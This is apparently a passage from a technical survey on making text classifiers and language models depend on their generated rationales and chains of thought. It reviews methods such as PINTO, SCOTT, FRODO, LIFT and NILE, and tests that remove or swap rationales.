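This classifier never sees the question and has no parameters except its word embeddings, so it has to use the text. But it can use only the individual words, not their combined meaning. The sentence "nobody meets friends to get indigestion" would probably raise the score of "indigestion". Training therefore rewards the generator for producing words close to the answer rather than reasons for it. For the question "what would use a musical instrument?", whose answer is "orchestra", one version produced "band orchestra music concert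 sing".

Latcinnik and Berant first checked that the method could work, using questions such as "What is a dog?" with six categories to choose from. With a single generated word, the similarity classifier was 84.0% accurate, close to the 86.5% of an ordinary model without generated text. On the five-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, its best version was only 58.0% accurate, against 71.0% for the ordinary model.

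An intermediate model helps to explain the 13-point gap. It scored answers almost the same way as the similarity classifier, but used a vector computed directly from the question instead of generated words, and was 63.7% accurate. About 7 points of the gap therefore came from not letting the question and the answer choices interact inside the language model. Latcinnik and Berant attribute the other 6 to how little information a few words can carry and to the difficulty of training through them. Longer text did not help. When the generator wrote three words in succession, 63% of them were repetitions, and penalties that reduced this to 19% also lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 49.0%.

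To recover the lost accuracy, they trained the similarity classifier together with a strong classifier, another large language model that received the question, an answer choice and the generated text. Training maximized the expected value of

log p_sim(a* | q, ĉ) + log p_LM(a* | q, ĉ),

where p_sim and p_LM are the probabilities that the similarity and strong classifiers give to the correct answer a*. The similarity term forces the generator to write something useful. Nothing in the strong classifier's term requires it to use the text, but the text is now an easy cue. Training also began with the similarity classifier alone, so the text was already informative when the strong classifier started to learn. This order probably reduced the risk of gradient starvation by cues in the question.

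To measure reliance, Latcinnik and Berant then replaced the text with zeros at test time and left the question in place.

| How the system was trained | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with text zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier without the similarity classifier | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Both classifiers, three generated words | 70.0% | 60.4% |
| Both classifiers, five generated words | 70.9% | 60.7% |
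| Strong classifier, separately trained generator, up to 30 words | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Ordinary model, no generated text | not applicable | 71.0% |

Latcinnik and Berant found that the unrestricted classifier ignored the generated text, which was meaningless. With the similarity classifier, the best system's accuracy fell by 10.2 points when they removed the text. Yet that system was no more accurate than the ordinary model, which used no generated text, so a classifier can rely heavily on a rationale without becoming more accurate.

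The ordinary model started from the same kind of language model as the strong classifier and reached 71.0% by itself, so an inherent inability to answer without the text does not explain the strong classifier's reliance on it. Joint training seems to have shifted some of the work of answering to the generated text, leaving the classifier less able to answer alone. Its accuracy fell to 60.7% when the text was blank, though some of that drop may be a reaction to the unfamiliar input. Guessing would give 20%, so the classifier could still answer most questions without the text.

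The separately trained generator had learned to write the correct answer. The classifier relied on this generator's text more than any other's, losing 18.3 points without it, but was 4.3 points less accurate than the ordinary model. Graduate students rated text for 50 questions and gave this generator the lowest score for reasonableness, 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for the five-word version. The sample is small, but it suggests that text the classifier relies on more is not necessarily better.

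The generated text could help or hurt individual answers. When asked where to store spare linens near one's socks, the three-word system wrote "closet bedroom drawer" and chose the correct answer, "dresser drawers", but it chose "home" when the text was zeroed. When asked what painful thing eating lunch can cause, it wrote "headache headaches pain" and chose "headache", but it chose the correct answer, "heartburn", when the text was zeroed.

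Yamaguchi and Nishida's image classifiers show a similar pattern. On photographs of birds, the default version was 80.99% accurate, slightly below the 83.48% of a model that produced no description. Replacing its descriptions with random tokens lowered its accuracy to 44.42%. It relied heavily on the text even though it also had access to the image features and the text did not improve its accuracy. But random tokens are so unlike ordinary descriptions that some of the drop may have occurred because they disrupted the classifier, rather than because useful content was lost.

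Limiting a classifier's knowledge makes it need the rationale only if the task is hard enough for it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered steps in chains of thought and found that the written reasoning influenced the answer more as tasks became harder for the model. The same classifier may therefore need its rationale for difficult questions and ignore it for easy ones. An engineer who later swaps in a stronger classifier may also remove the limit without noticing. Withholding the question from the classifier is a restriction that remains after an upgrade.

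The classifier must still be able to use what the generator writes, so the weakest classifier is not the best choice. Latcinnik and Berant suggest replacing word similarity with a more capable model that is not trained along with the generator. Such a model could use the meaning of a sentence rather than match its words. Because its parameters stay fixed, it could not learn a private code with the generator, although the generator could still exploit its existing weaknesses.

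### One rationale or one for each answer

A generator that writes a single rationale may have to choose an answer first, so the classifier only has to identify which answer the text supports. Wiegreffe and colleagues point to one remedy in NILE, a 2020 system that writes a rationale for every possible label and lets the classifier choose among them. Because every label has a rationale supporting it, the mention of a label doesn't tell the classifier which one to choose.

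A generator that does not see the answer choices cannot choose among them, but it may write text that fits none of them well. For the question "where would you find a monkey in the wild?", Latcinnik and Berant's generator wrote "wild woods bush range forest". This is reasonable, but the expected answer was "Thailand". In a sample of cases that the strong classifier got right and the similarity classifier got wrong, they found that about two-thirds of the errors arose because the generator could not take the wrong choices into account. Writing a rationale for each choice would avoid this problem.

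However, that design would be hard to combine with hiding the question from the classifier. For the hamburger item, a generator might write that friends enjoy a meal together, that hamburgers taste good and that greasy meat upsets the stomach. All three statements are reasonable, and the classifier can't choose between them without knowing that the question asks about people's intentions. But once it has the question, it can answer without using any of the rationales. The design also requires a fixed list of answers and a separate generation for each. The generator therefore has to argue for the wrong answers too, which a fluent model may do convincingly.

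### Showing the rationale that the classifier received

None of these restrictions helps the reader if the system displays a different text from the one the classifier used. ELV has this problem. *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presents the system for tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews. Its explanations resemble rules, for example that a review is positive because the word "wonderful" occurs shortly before "food".

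When ELV receives a new sentence, it finds the most similar sentences in its training data and retrieves ten of their explanations. BERT reads the new sentence with each explanation in turn, and the classifier predicts a label from the averaged results. A separate generator then writes an explanation from the sentence and the predicted label. The user sees this new explanation, which the classifier never received. Zhou and colleagues used retrieved explanations for the prediction because explanations generated without a label were often irrelevant or misleading.

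ELV's performance appears to depend on the retrieved explanations. On restaurant reviews, its F1 score was 77.8, compared with 75.4 for BERT without explanations, and it fell to 73.2 when Zhou and colleagues randomly replaced 80% of the words in the explanations. But these results are not evidence that the displayed explanation affects the label.

Five graduate students rated ELV's displayed explanations as more consistent with its predictions than those of a similar generator trained without ELV's method (3.51 against 3.14 out of 5). Zhou and colleagues take the ratings as a sign that the explanations are relevant to the model's decision-making. But the students could not see how the model made its decisions, so their ratings measure plausibility. Zhou and colleagues concede that the generator can produce any explanation that seems to suit the label. They add that this problem is partly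 reduced because generated explanations join the collection the classifier later retrieves from. The explanations may then influence other predictions, but not the ones they were written to explain.

A system should therefore record and display the exact text that the classifier receives. Showing readers a summary or polished version creates the same gap as in ELV, and so does showing a long rationale when the classifier receives only its opening.

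### The designs compared

The performance losses below come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the designs. All except the one in the first row are differences in accuracy.

| Design | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier sees only an extract (Jain and colleagues) | The classifier uses no words outside the extract | 1 to 9 points of F1 compared with the full text |
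| Classifier sees only a generated rationale, plus any answer choices (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | The classifier cannot answer from the question | 1.8 points on e-SNLI and about 16 on CoS-E, compared with the input alone |
| Model answers from its chain of thought alone (Viteri and colleagues) | The answer stage cannot read the question | 3.6 points on average, and 13.2 on MMLU, compared with a visible question |
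| Word-similarity classifier alone (Latcinnik and Berant) | The answer depends on the generated words, but not on their order or argument | 13.0 points compared with an ordinary model |
| Strong classifier trained with a word-similarity classifier (Latcinnik and Berant) | None, but removing the text lowered accuracy by 10.2 points | 0.1 points compared with an ordinary model |
| Strong classifier with question and text, no restriction (Latcinnik and Berant) | None, and removing the text had no effect on accuracy | 1.0 point compared with an ordinary model |
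| One rationale for each answer | Naming an answer does not reveal which is correct, but bypass remains possible if the classifier sees the question | One generation per answer, and a fixed list of answers |
| Explanation written after the prediction, as displayed by ELV (Zhou and colleagues) | The displayed explanation did not cause the answer | No loss of accuracy, but the reader does not see what the classifier used |

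## Training the classifier not to bypass the rationale

A builder can keep a strong classifier, let it see the question, and change only how it is trained. The aim is to stop the classifier from using cues in the question and answer choices as a shortcut, even cues as simple as two words that often occur together. One CommonsenseQA question asks where to put leftover cake. A generator wrote "Refrigerator is used to store food" for one choice and "Oven is used to bake cakes" for another. A classifier trained on such rationales in the ordinary way still chose "oven", perhaps because cakes and ovens are often mentioned together.

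### Lower confidence when the rationale is damaged

The cake example comes from PINTO, in which Wang and colleagues added a second loss to the classifier's ordinary one. The rationales come from GPT-NeoX, a language model with 20 billion parameters. Its weights stay fixed, so it cannot learn the dataset's shortcuts. It writes a short rationale for each answer choice, using a prompt that contains seven worked examples, the new question, all the choices and the one choice to support. The prompt does not indicate which choice is correct.

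Wang and colleagues assume the generator will find accurate, relevant knowledge only for the correct choice. The oven sentence fits this assumption because it is true but gives no reason to put a cake there. Sometimes the generator's text contradicts the choice it should support. When given the answer "yes" to whether every astronaut has survived their space journey, the generator wrote that astronauts have died in space. A classifier that follows the meaning of the text can use such contradictions too.

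The classifier is T5-base, with 220 million parameters. It scores each choice a_i using the question q, the full set of choices A and the rationale r_i for that choice. The score is the average log probability of the choice's tokens t_i:

ρ_i = (1 / |a_i|) Σ_j log P(t_i^j | t_i^1, …, t_i^(j−1), q, A, r_i).

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If R is the set of rationales, the standard loss is

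L_std = −Σ_i Q(a_i) log P(a_i | q, A, R),

where the target Q is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others.

The second loss uses damaged rationales, R′. At each training step, the system picks one of two kinds of damage at random. Masking blocks the classifier's attention to all the rationale's tokens, and replacement swaps 30% of them for random tokens from the vocabulary. The loss is

L_c-reg = −Σ_i Q′(a_i) log P(a_i | q, A, R′),

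with Q′(a_i) = (1 − ε) Q(a_i) + ε / |A|.

This target is an example of label smoothing, which spreads a share ε of the probability evenly over all the choices. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses.

For the hamburger question, which has three choices, setting ε to 0.3 gives smoothed targets of 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 for "have fun" and 0.1 each for "tasty" and "indigestion". A classifier that ignores the rationale must give the same probabilities whether or not the rationale is damaged. It minimizes its total loss by giving 0.9 to "have fun" and 0.05 to each of the others, for a loss of 0.79 (using natural logarithms). A classifier that can tell the two cases apart can give "have fun" almost 1 with an intact rationale and 0.8 with a damaged one, which lowers the total loss to 0.64. This objective therefore penalizes bypass, while the ordinary objective does not.

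But a classifier can avoid the penalty without following the rationale's reasons. It could answer from the question and check the rationale only for signs of damage, which are easy to spot when 30% of the tokens are random. It also never has to change its answer, because the correct choice keeps the highest target for any ε below 1.

### Why the effect on accuracy is small

Wang and colleagues compared PINTO with the same system trained on the standard loss alone, and with question dropout, which removes the question from some training examples. They then tested each classifier with unsuitable rationales, which the generator wrote after being given the original answer choices with a random question. The table gives accuracy in percent and the resulting drops in percentage points.

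| Training | CommonsenseQA | Fall | OpenBookQA | Fall | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 58.68 | – | 55.85 | – | 58.12 |
| Ordinary training | 59.48 | 0.88 | 56.65 | 0.35 | 57.11 |
| Question dropout | 59.64 | 2.06 | 57.55 | 0.55 | 51.45 |
| PINTO | 61.67 | 2.62 | 58.85 | 1.55 | 60.87 |

OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need several facts. The CommonsenseQA gain is much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.31 points for PINTO. The StrategyQA gain is less certain because the standard deviation there was 2.66.

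With unsuitable rationales, PINTO's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 2.62 points, about three times the fall under ordinary training but only about 32 of the 1,221 questions. One reason the fall was small is that the rationales had added only 2.99 points. Without their help, accuracy was about 59.05%, close to the 58.68% of a classifier given no rationales. A classifier that relies on the question alone when a rationale doesn't help can lose little more than the rationales had added. The second loss encourages this reliance on the question, since it still favours the correct answer when the rationale is damaged.

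The test is also mild. The unsuitable rationales were written for the original choices, so a sentence about refrigerators storing food could still appear beside "refrigerator". Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence, which the second loss trains. The small fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores its rationales, but it shows that most of its correct answers do not need a suitable rationale.

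Masking and replacement each improved PINTO's accuracy on CommonsenseQA when used alone, to 60.46% and 60.38% respectively. But masking alone lowered LAS, a score for how well the rationales help another model predict the classifier's answers, from 18.75 under ordinary training to 17.44. Masking teaches the classifier to be less certain when it can't see a rationale, but that may do little to teach it how to interpret one.

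PINTO also outperformed ordinary training with a stronger classifier, RoBERTa-Large. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 71.44% without rationales, 73.98% with ordinary training and 74.73% with PINTO. The second loss therefore added 0.75 points, compared with 2.19 with T5-base. On OpenBookQA, it added 2.7 points, slightly more than with T5-base.

### Hiding the question some of the time

Question dropout is simpler. It removes the question from some training examples, so the classifier must choose between the answers using only the choices and rationales. This encourages it to learn from the rationales. The classifier sees the question again at test time. Because dropout withholds the question only some of the time, unlike designs that always withhold it, it doesn't guarantee that the classifier won't bypass the rationale.

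Question dropout made little difference to accuracy on CommonsenseQA, but on StrategyQA it lowered accuracy by 5.66 points compared with ordinary training, to little better than guessing. This is probably because the answers "yes" and "no" mean nothing without a question, so the classifier learns little from training examples with the question removed. With RoBERTa-Large, question dropout also lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, by 2.17 points.

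### Training on rationales for wrong answers

A more demanding method trains the classifier to change its answer when the rationale supports another one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, used it to train small student models. The student, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, writes a rationale and then answers. GPT-NeoX, as the teacher, supplies two rationales for each training question, one for the correct answer and one, r′, for a wrong answer a′. The student learns from the first in the usual way. It also receives r′ as though it had written it, and learns to answer a′ by minimizing

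L_counterfactual = −Σ_i log P(t_i | q, r′, t_<i),

where t_i are the tokens of a′. If r′ for the hamburger question said that greasy meat upsets the stomach, the student would have to answer "indigestion". The same question now leads to different answers in training, so the question alone is not enough to predict them.

However, SCOTT labels each example as factual or counterfactual to avoid confusing the student, so a student could learn to follow the rationale only under the counterfactual label and otherwise keep answering from the question. To test reliance, the researchers replaced half the tokens in the students' own rationales with random ones. Accuracy fell further for students that had received the counterfactual training, which suggests that their reliance on the rationale extended at least partly beyond the counterfactual label. A student trained on human rationales lost as little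 as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA.

The training rationales also have to support their answers, or the student may learn to write rationales and choose answers as two separate tasks. In a sample of 100 rationales from GPT-3, 37% did not justify the answer. GPT-NeoX, for example, explained that someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries because the back is not a fruit. SCOTT's teacher therefore favours words that are more likely when it is given the correct answer than when it is given a wrong one. For StrategyQA, this raised the share of rationales that annotators judged to support the answer from 48% to 63%. Larger students were more accurate, but their rationales were less useful for predicting their answers.

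FRODO, which Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, introduced, uses a separate generator and classifier. The generator learns to prefer correct rationales to irrelevant ones and to ones that lead to a different answer. The classifier has three losses. If x is the question, r_w and r_l are rationales for the right and wrong answers, and y_w and y_l are those answers, the first two are

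−log P(y_w | x, r_w) and −log P(y_l | x, r_l).

The third compares the score h of the correct answer under each rationale:

max(0, 1 − [h(x, r_w, y_w) − h(x, r_l, y_w)]).

It is zero only if the correct rationale raises that score by at least 1. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign before the difference, which would reward the reverse of what the text describes.)

Paul and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when they replaced GPT-4's correct rationales with ones supporting a different answer. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell 32.2 points for a classifier trained on rationales in the ordinary way and 39.9 for FRODO. On QuaRel, a set of questions about physical relationships, it fell 29.2 and 31.2 points respectively. Without the second loss, FRODO's accuracy fell 34.6 points on StrategyQA and 28.7 on QuaRel, so that loss accounts for most of the improvement. These falls are much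 larger than PINTO's, partly because the replacement rationales supported another answer instead of merely being unsuitable.

A classifier trained with SCOTT or FRODO can satisfy the counterfactual loss by copying the answer from the rationale, since a rationale written for a wrong answer often states that answer. Paul and colleagues report that classifiers already learn to do this in ordinary training on multiple-choice tasks, where the rationales often contain the answer. A classifier trained to follow wrong rationales may also repeat the generator's mistakes. PINTO's lower-confidence target makes this less likely, so it is safer when the classifier is often more accurate than the generator.

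### Training models to depend on their own reasoning

Recent methods apply the same idea to chains of thought. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replace one step of a model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact and let the model continue from there. They score the step by how far the log probability of the original answer falls. They then train the model on continuations that the replacement disrupted, giving more weight to those where the fall was larger, but they do not train it to write the irrelevant fact itself.

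One test question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast kind of dance music, at a funeral. Qwen3-4B answered correctly both before and after this training. Before the training, every step it wrote scored 0.000, meaning that replacing a step did not change the answer's probability. Afterwards the steps averaged 3.017, meaning that replacing one made the answer about 20 times less likely.

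The average score rose for all three models on all three datasets. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B fell from 50% to 41% on GSM8K, a drop larger than the stated margins of error can explain. The training also includes correct answers after disrupted reasoning. Giving these more weight improved accuracy but generally reduced dependence. On GSM8K, including them raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 39.2% to 86.7% but lowered its dependence score from 3.138 to 1.330.

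*CRoS*, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses and training favours those with higher rewards. Among correct responses, it gives a higher reward to reasoning whose order matters. If s is the original chain, s̃_1 to s̃_M are shuffled copies, and ℓ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens given the question and a chain, the score is

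F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σ_j ℓ(s̃_j).

The experiments used two shuffles per chain. A fixed copy of the original model computes ℓ, so the reward measures how much the order matters to that copy, which may differ from how much it matters to the trained model.

Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others, where its accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% when only correct answers earned a reward. In another test, they added hints to the questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time, up from 20.2% before training and 18.8% with the answer-only reward. But the model also deferred more often to suggested answers and refused fewer unanswerable questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that because the model relies more on its reasoning, it is more likely to give any answer that appears there as its final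 response.

Jia and colleagues leave the reasoning intact. One of their methods, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a normally trained model did, and was equally accurate without hints. But when it followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time, whereas that share declined under normal training. This helps someone checking the model's reasoning. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instead rewards reasoning that helps a second model predict the first model's answers to altered inputs.

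Accuracy does not reliably show whether such training has worked. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow intermediate results that the researchers had edited. On RiceChem, a set of graded chemistry answers, the score for following the edits rose from 0.52 to 0.73, compared with 0.63 for stronger instructions. On AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92, but the score for following the edits barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.29.

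### Learning only the damage seen in training

Training with damaged rationales may only teach a model to react to that kind of damage. A classifier that becomes less confident whenever it sees random tokens has not necessarily learned to use an intact rationale. When Yu and colleagues rewarded models for changing their answers after part of the reasoning was cut off, the outcome was worse, because the models wrote less useful reasoning. Under two such rewards, chains averaged 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the answer-only reward, and no more than 30% explicitly derived the answer. If the reasoning does not settle the answer, the answer is close to a guess and changes easily when the text is cut. A different reward, for reacting to inserted mistakes, reduced self-correction from 18% of chains to 12%.

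Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They trained three models to do well on one test of dependence and then applied others. The four main tests involved cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, replacing the text with filler, and paraphrasing it. Performance on a test not used in training improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. About half would improve by chance if training had no general effect, so some of the learning carried over, but not reliably.

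The effect can be narrow. On OpenBookQA, training Llama 3.1 8B on inserted mistakes raised its score on that test from 0.097 to 0.191, but its score for shortened reasoning fell slightly, from 0.121 to 0.119. Paraphrasing changes only the wording, so the answer should stay the same, yet training on inserted mistakes made models do worse on the paraphrasing test in 8 of 12 comparisons. Sun and colleagues conclude that teaching a model to react to changes can make it less stable when the meaning has not changed.

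Other results are more encouraging because models also became more sensitive to changes they had not been trained on. PINTO was trained on masked and random tokens, but fluent, unsuitable rationales also reduced its accuracy more than they did under ordinary training. SCOTT's students became more sensitive to random tokens without being trained on them. LIFT's models improved on two tests outside their training. Mistral-7B's score on StrategyQA rose from 0.03 to 0.29 when a step was replaced but all the later steps stayed the same, and from 0.21 to 0.64 when the rest of the reasoning was deleted.

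Viteri and colleagues trained models to answer without seeing the question, using no damaged reasoning in that training. Several kinds of damage to the reasoning still lowered the probability of these models' answers more than they did for matched models that could see the question. These results are further evidence that dependence on the reasoning can extend beyond the damage used in training, but Sun and colleagues found mixed results, so a builder should check each system. The check should include at least one kind of damage absent from training and a paraphrase that ought to leave the answer unchanged.

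## Testing use by removing or swapping the rationale

A tester can check whether a trained classifier uses its rationales by changing only the rationales, keeping the classifier's weights fixed, and seeing whether the answers change. The tester first saves the rationale for each test case, the classifier's answer and the probability it gives to every possible answer, then runs the same cases with four kinds of altered input.

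| Altered input | If many answers change | If few answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Question without its rationale | The classifier relied on the rationale, or the missing text disrupted it | The classifier can reach the same answers from the question |
| Rationale without its question | The rationale was not enough by itself | The rationale justifies the answer or gives it away |
| Question with a rationale from another case with the same label | The classifier depends on whether the rationale fits the question | The classifier ignores the rationale, or uses only what rationales for that label have in common |
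| Question with its own rationale, paraphrased | The classifier is sensitive to wording, so the other results are hard to interpret | New wording alone doesn't explain changes in the other tests |

The swapped-in rationale should come from an example with the same label, because rationales often reveal their labels. Suppose an e-SNLI pair is neutral and the tester swaps in a rationale written for a contradiction. If the classifier predicts "contradiction", it may have used the new reasons, or it may only have detected which label they support. A rationale from another neutral pair supports the same label as the original, but its reasons don't fit the current pair. CommonsenseQA questions don't share a set of labels, so the tester can instead choose a rationale that mentions none of the current question's answer choices.

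The paraphrase is a control and must be written carefully. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes an instruction that would suit this purpose, which tells a language model to rewrite the reasoning in different words, keep every piece of information and the order of the steps, and stop before the final answer.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

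DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, define two scores for tests of this kind. Their rationales are words selected from the input. If m(x)_j is the probability that model m gives to its predicted answer j for the input x, and r is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j,

where x∖r is the input with the rationale removed. High comprehensiveness means that the model became less confident without those words. Low sufficiency means that the words alone were nearly enough to reproduce its confidence, so a lower score is better. (Some later papers reverse the sign.) A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident after the rationale was removed.

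For a generated rationale, x consists of the question q and the rationale r. Comprehensiveness becomes p(a | q, r) − p(a | q) and sufficiency becomes p(a | q, r) − p(a | r), where a is the classifier's original answer. Suppose a classifier gives "have fun" a probability of 0.95 with the hamburger question and its rationale, 0.90 with the question alone and 0.80 with the rationale and the answer choices. Comprehensiveness is then 0.05 and sufficiency is 0.15. Low comprehensiveness may mean only that the question was enough for the classifier to reach its answer, because deleting a generated rationale leaves the whole question in place, while deleting selected words removes part of the evidence.

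Both scores need a baseline, since removing almost any words has some effect. DeYoung and colleagues used several methods to rank the words in CoS-E questions by importance to a classifier, and averaged the scores over different numbers of removed words. Ranking by the classifier's attention weights gave a comprehensiveness of 0.080, barely above the 0.072 for a random ranking. LIME, which estimates importance by varying the input and observing the output, scored 0.223. But the attention ranking matched the words people had marked better than LIME's did (0.606 against 0.544), so the more plausible selection had less influence on the answer.

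### NILE and the wording shortcut

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, used both removal and swapping on a system that writes one rationale for every possible label. Three copies of GPT-2, a language model, each learned to write e-SNLI explanations for one label. A classifier built on RoBERTa then reads the sentence pair and all three rationales, and chooses a label. In one test case, the premise says that two men on bicycles are competing in a race, and the hypothesis says that a few people are catching fish. The correct label is contradiction. The generators wrote:

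- for entailment, that two men are a few people and "catching fish is a form of competition";
- for contradiction, "competing and catching are different actions";
- for neutral, "Competing in a race does not imply catching fish."

Kumar and Talukdar tried three ways of scoring the labels. The Independent design scores each rationale separately. If t_x is the rationale for label x, and p and h are the premise and hypothesis, the score is

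l_x = W · F(p, h, t_x),

where F is the RoBERTa network and W a set of learned weights. The same network and weights score all three rationales.

The Aggregate design lets a bad rationale for one label count as evidence for another. If the rationale for entailment is "A dog is a cat", for example, its falsehood suggests a contradiction. The network produces a score V₁ for each rationale's support of its own label and a score V₂ for evidence against it. The label scores are

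l_entail = log(exp V₁(t_entail) + exp V₂(t_contradict))

l_contradict = log(exp V₁(t_contradict) + exp V₂(t_entail))

l_neutral = V₁(t_neutral).

The Append design joins the sentence pair and all three rationales into one text, and the network produces three scores from that text. This design allows the network to ignore the rationales and use only the sentence pair.

Kumar and Talukdar noticed that the classifier in the Independent design may use a rationale only to identify which label it is scoring. It can't ignore the rationales entirely, because its three inputs would then be equivalent and every label would get the same score. But explanations for different labels tend to have different wording, such as "does not imply" for neutral. The classifier can recognise a neutral rationale from its wording, decide from the two sentences whether the pair is neutral, and score the rationale accordingly.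 Any other neutral rationale would work just as well.

Kumar and Talukdar's fix adds training examples in which the wording doesn't help the classifier. For a sentence pair labeled entailment, the classifier must score the pair's own entailment rationale above entailment rationales sampled from other pairs. The sentence pair and the type of rationale are the same in each comparison, so the classifier has to use something in the rationale's content. They applied the fix to the Independent and Aggregate designs, which score rationales one at a time.

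They then tested each version on about 10,000 development cases. For the swap, they replaced each rationale with a random one of the same type. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Version | Pair and rationales | Pair alone | Rationales alone | Pair and swapped rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append, without the fix | 91.7 | 91.2 | 72.9 | 88.5 |
| Independent, without the fix | 91.6 | 33.8 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
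| Aggregate, without the fix | 91.6 | 33.8 | 74.5 | 89.6 |
| Independent, with the fix | 91.3 | 33.8 | 46.1 | 35.3 |
| Aggregate, with the fix | 91.2 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 31.6 |

Removing the rationales and leaving only the sentence pair hardly changed the Append version's score. Unsuitable rationales lowered it by 3.2 points, more than removing them did, so the model's answers still depended partly on the rationale text.

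The design of the other versions guarantees their fall to 33.8%, so the fall doesn't show that they rely heavily on the rationales. Without rationales, the Independent network receives the same input three times and gives all three labels the same score. In the Aggregate design, entailment and contradiction always tie, with neutral below them. Each system therefore gives every example the same label and is right about a third of the time, regardless of what it learned in training.

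Swapping the rationale is much more informative than removing it. Without the fix, the Independent version was still 88.1% accurate when given rationales about other people doing other things, so its answers depended very little on the rationales' content. With the fix, the swap reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to chance.

The swap test shows that the versions without the fix are not more faithful, so choosing by sufficiency would have meant picking the wrong system. With rationales alone, those versions were 69% to 75% accurate, against 41% to 46% for the versions with the fix. Kumar and Talukdar remark that this higher accuracy seems to make the versions without the fix more faithful.

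Human ratings did not show the difference either. Five annotators judged the rationales for the chosen labels in 100 test cases. On average, they considered 80.8 correct for the Independent version without the fix and 82.4 for the version with it. A third system, which chose its label from the sentence pair and then displayed the matching rationale, scored 81.4, although its rationales could not affect its answers. The ratings are close because all three systems use the same generators and differ only in how they choose a label.

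The fix made the classifier use its rationales but did not make it more accurate. On the test set, the fixed Independent version scored 90.73%, while a classifier that read only the sentence pairs scored 91.49%. The gap was wider on MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs from many kinds of speech and writing. Without further training, the two classifiers scored 72.91% and 79.29% there. The generators had learned from explanations of image captions and wrote fewer correct rationales for MultiNLI.

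The result with the fix also needs some caution, because the system had trained on the same kind of mismatch that the test used. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the classifier may have learned other shortcuts. For example, it might check whether the rationale shares words with the sentence pair, then go back to recognising the rationale's type. A random rationale about a child and an aeroplane would fail that check for the sentence pair about cyclists, and accuracy would collapse even though the classifier had not followed any reasoning.

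A closer swap could test for this. Crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis for each label to go with every premise, so the cyclists' premise also appears with other hypotheses. The tester could generate a neutral rationale for one of those pairs and use it to replace the neutral rationale for the fishing hypothesis. The new rationale would still mention the men or the race. If the classifier accepted it, word overlap would be a likely explanation.

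### Drops caused by unfamiliar input

The main objection to removal tests is that a classifier trained with rationales has never seen an input without one. Its accuracy might fall because the input is unlike its training data, not because it has lost information it was using.

An experiment with images shows how large this effect can be. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on ImageNet and then replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average value. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, so most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on altered images.

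In a similar comparison for NILE, Kumar and Talukdar trained another Independent classifier on rationales alone, and it was 84.69% accurate on the development set. The Independent classifier trained on both sentence pairs and rationales, without the fix, scored only 69.4% when it received the rationales alone. The rationales were equally informative in both cases, so the second classifier scored lower because it had not learned to work without the sentences.

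Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection to removing text needs restating. They argue that if removing text changes a single trained classifier's output, the removal certainly caused the change, but the change is hard to interpret. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then tests it by replacing the word with BERT's mask token, a symbol for missing text. The token never appeared in the labeled training data, so the classifier did not learn how to label it. Its answer will depend largely on its initial weights and training settings, whereas people expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned.

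The loss in accuracy also depends on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from texts in five ways and compared the losses. Blocking attention to the words and replacing them with the mask token did the least damage. For BERT on short film-review sentences, setting the words' numerical representations to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did. Latcinnik and Berant used this more damaging method in their test.

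To make classifiers familiar with missing text, Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training example with the same correct label but most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered inputs. It also reduced the comprehensiveness of LIME's selections on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, from 52.02 to 36.25 points, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the first figure.

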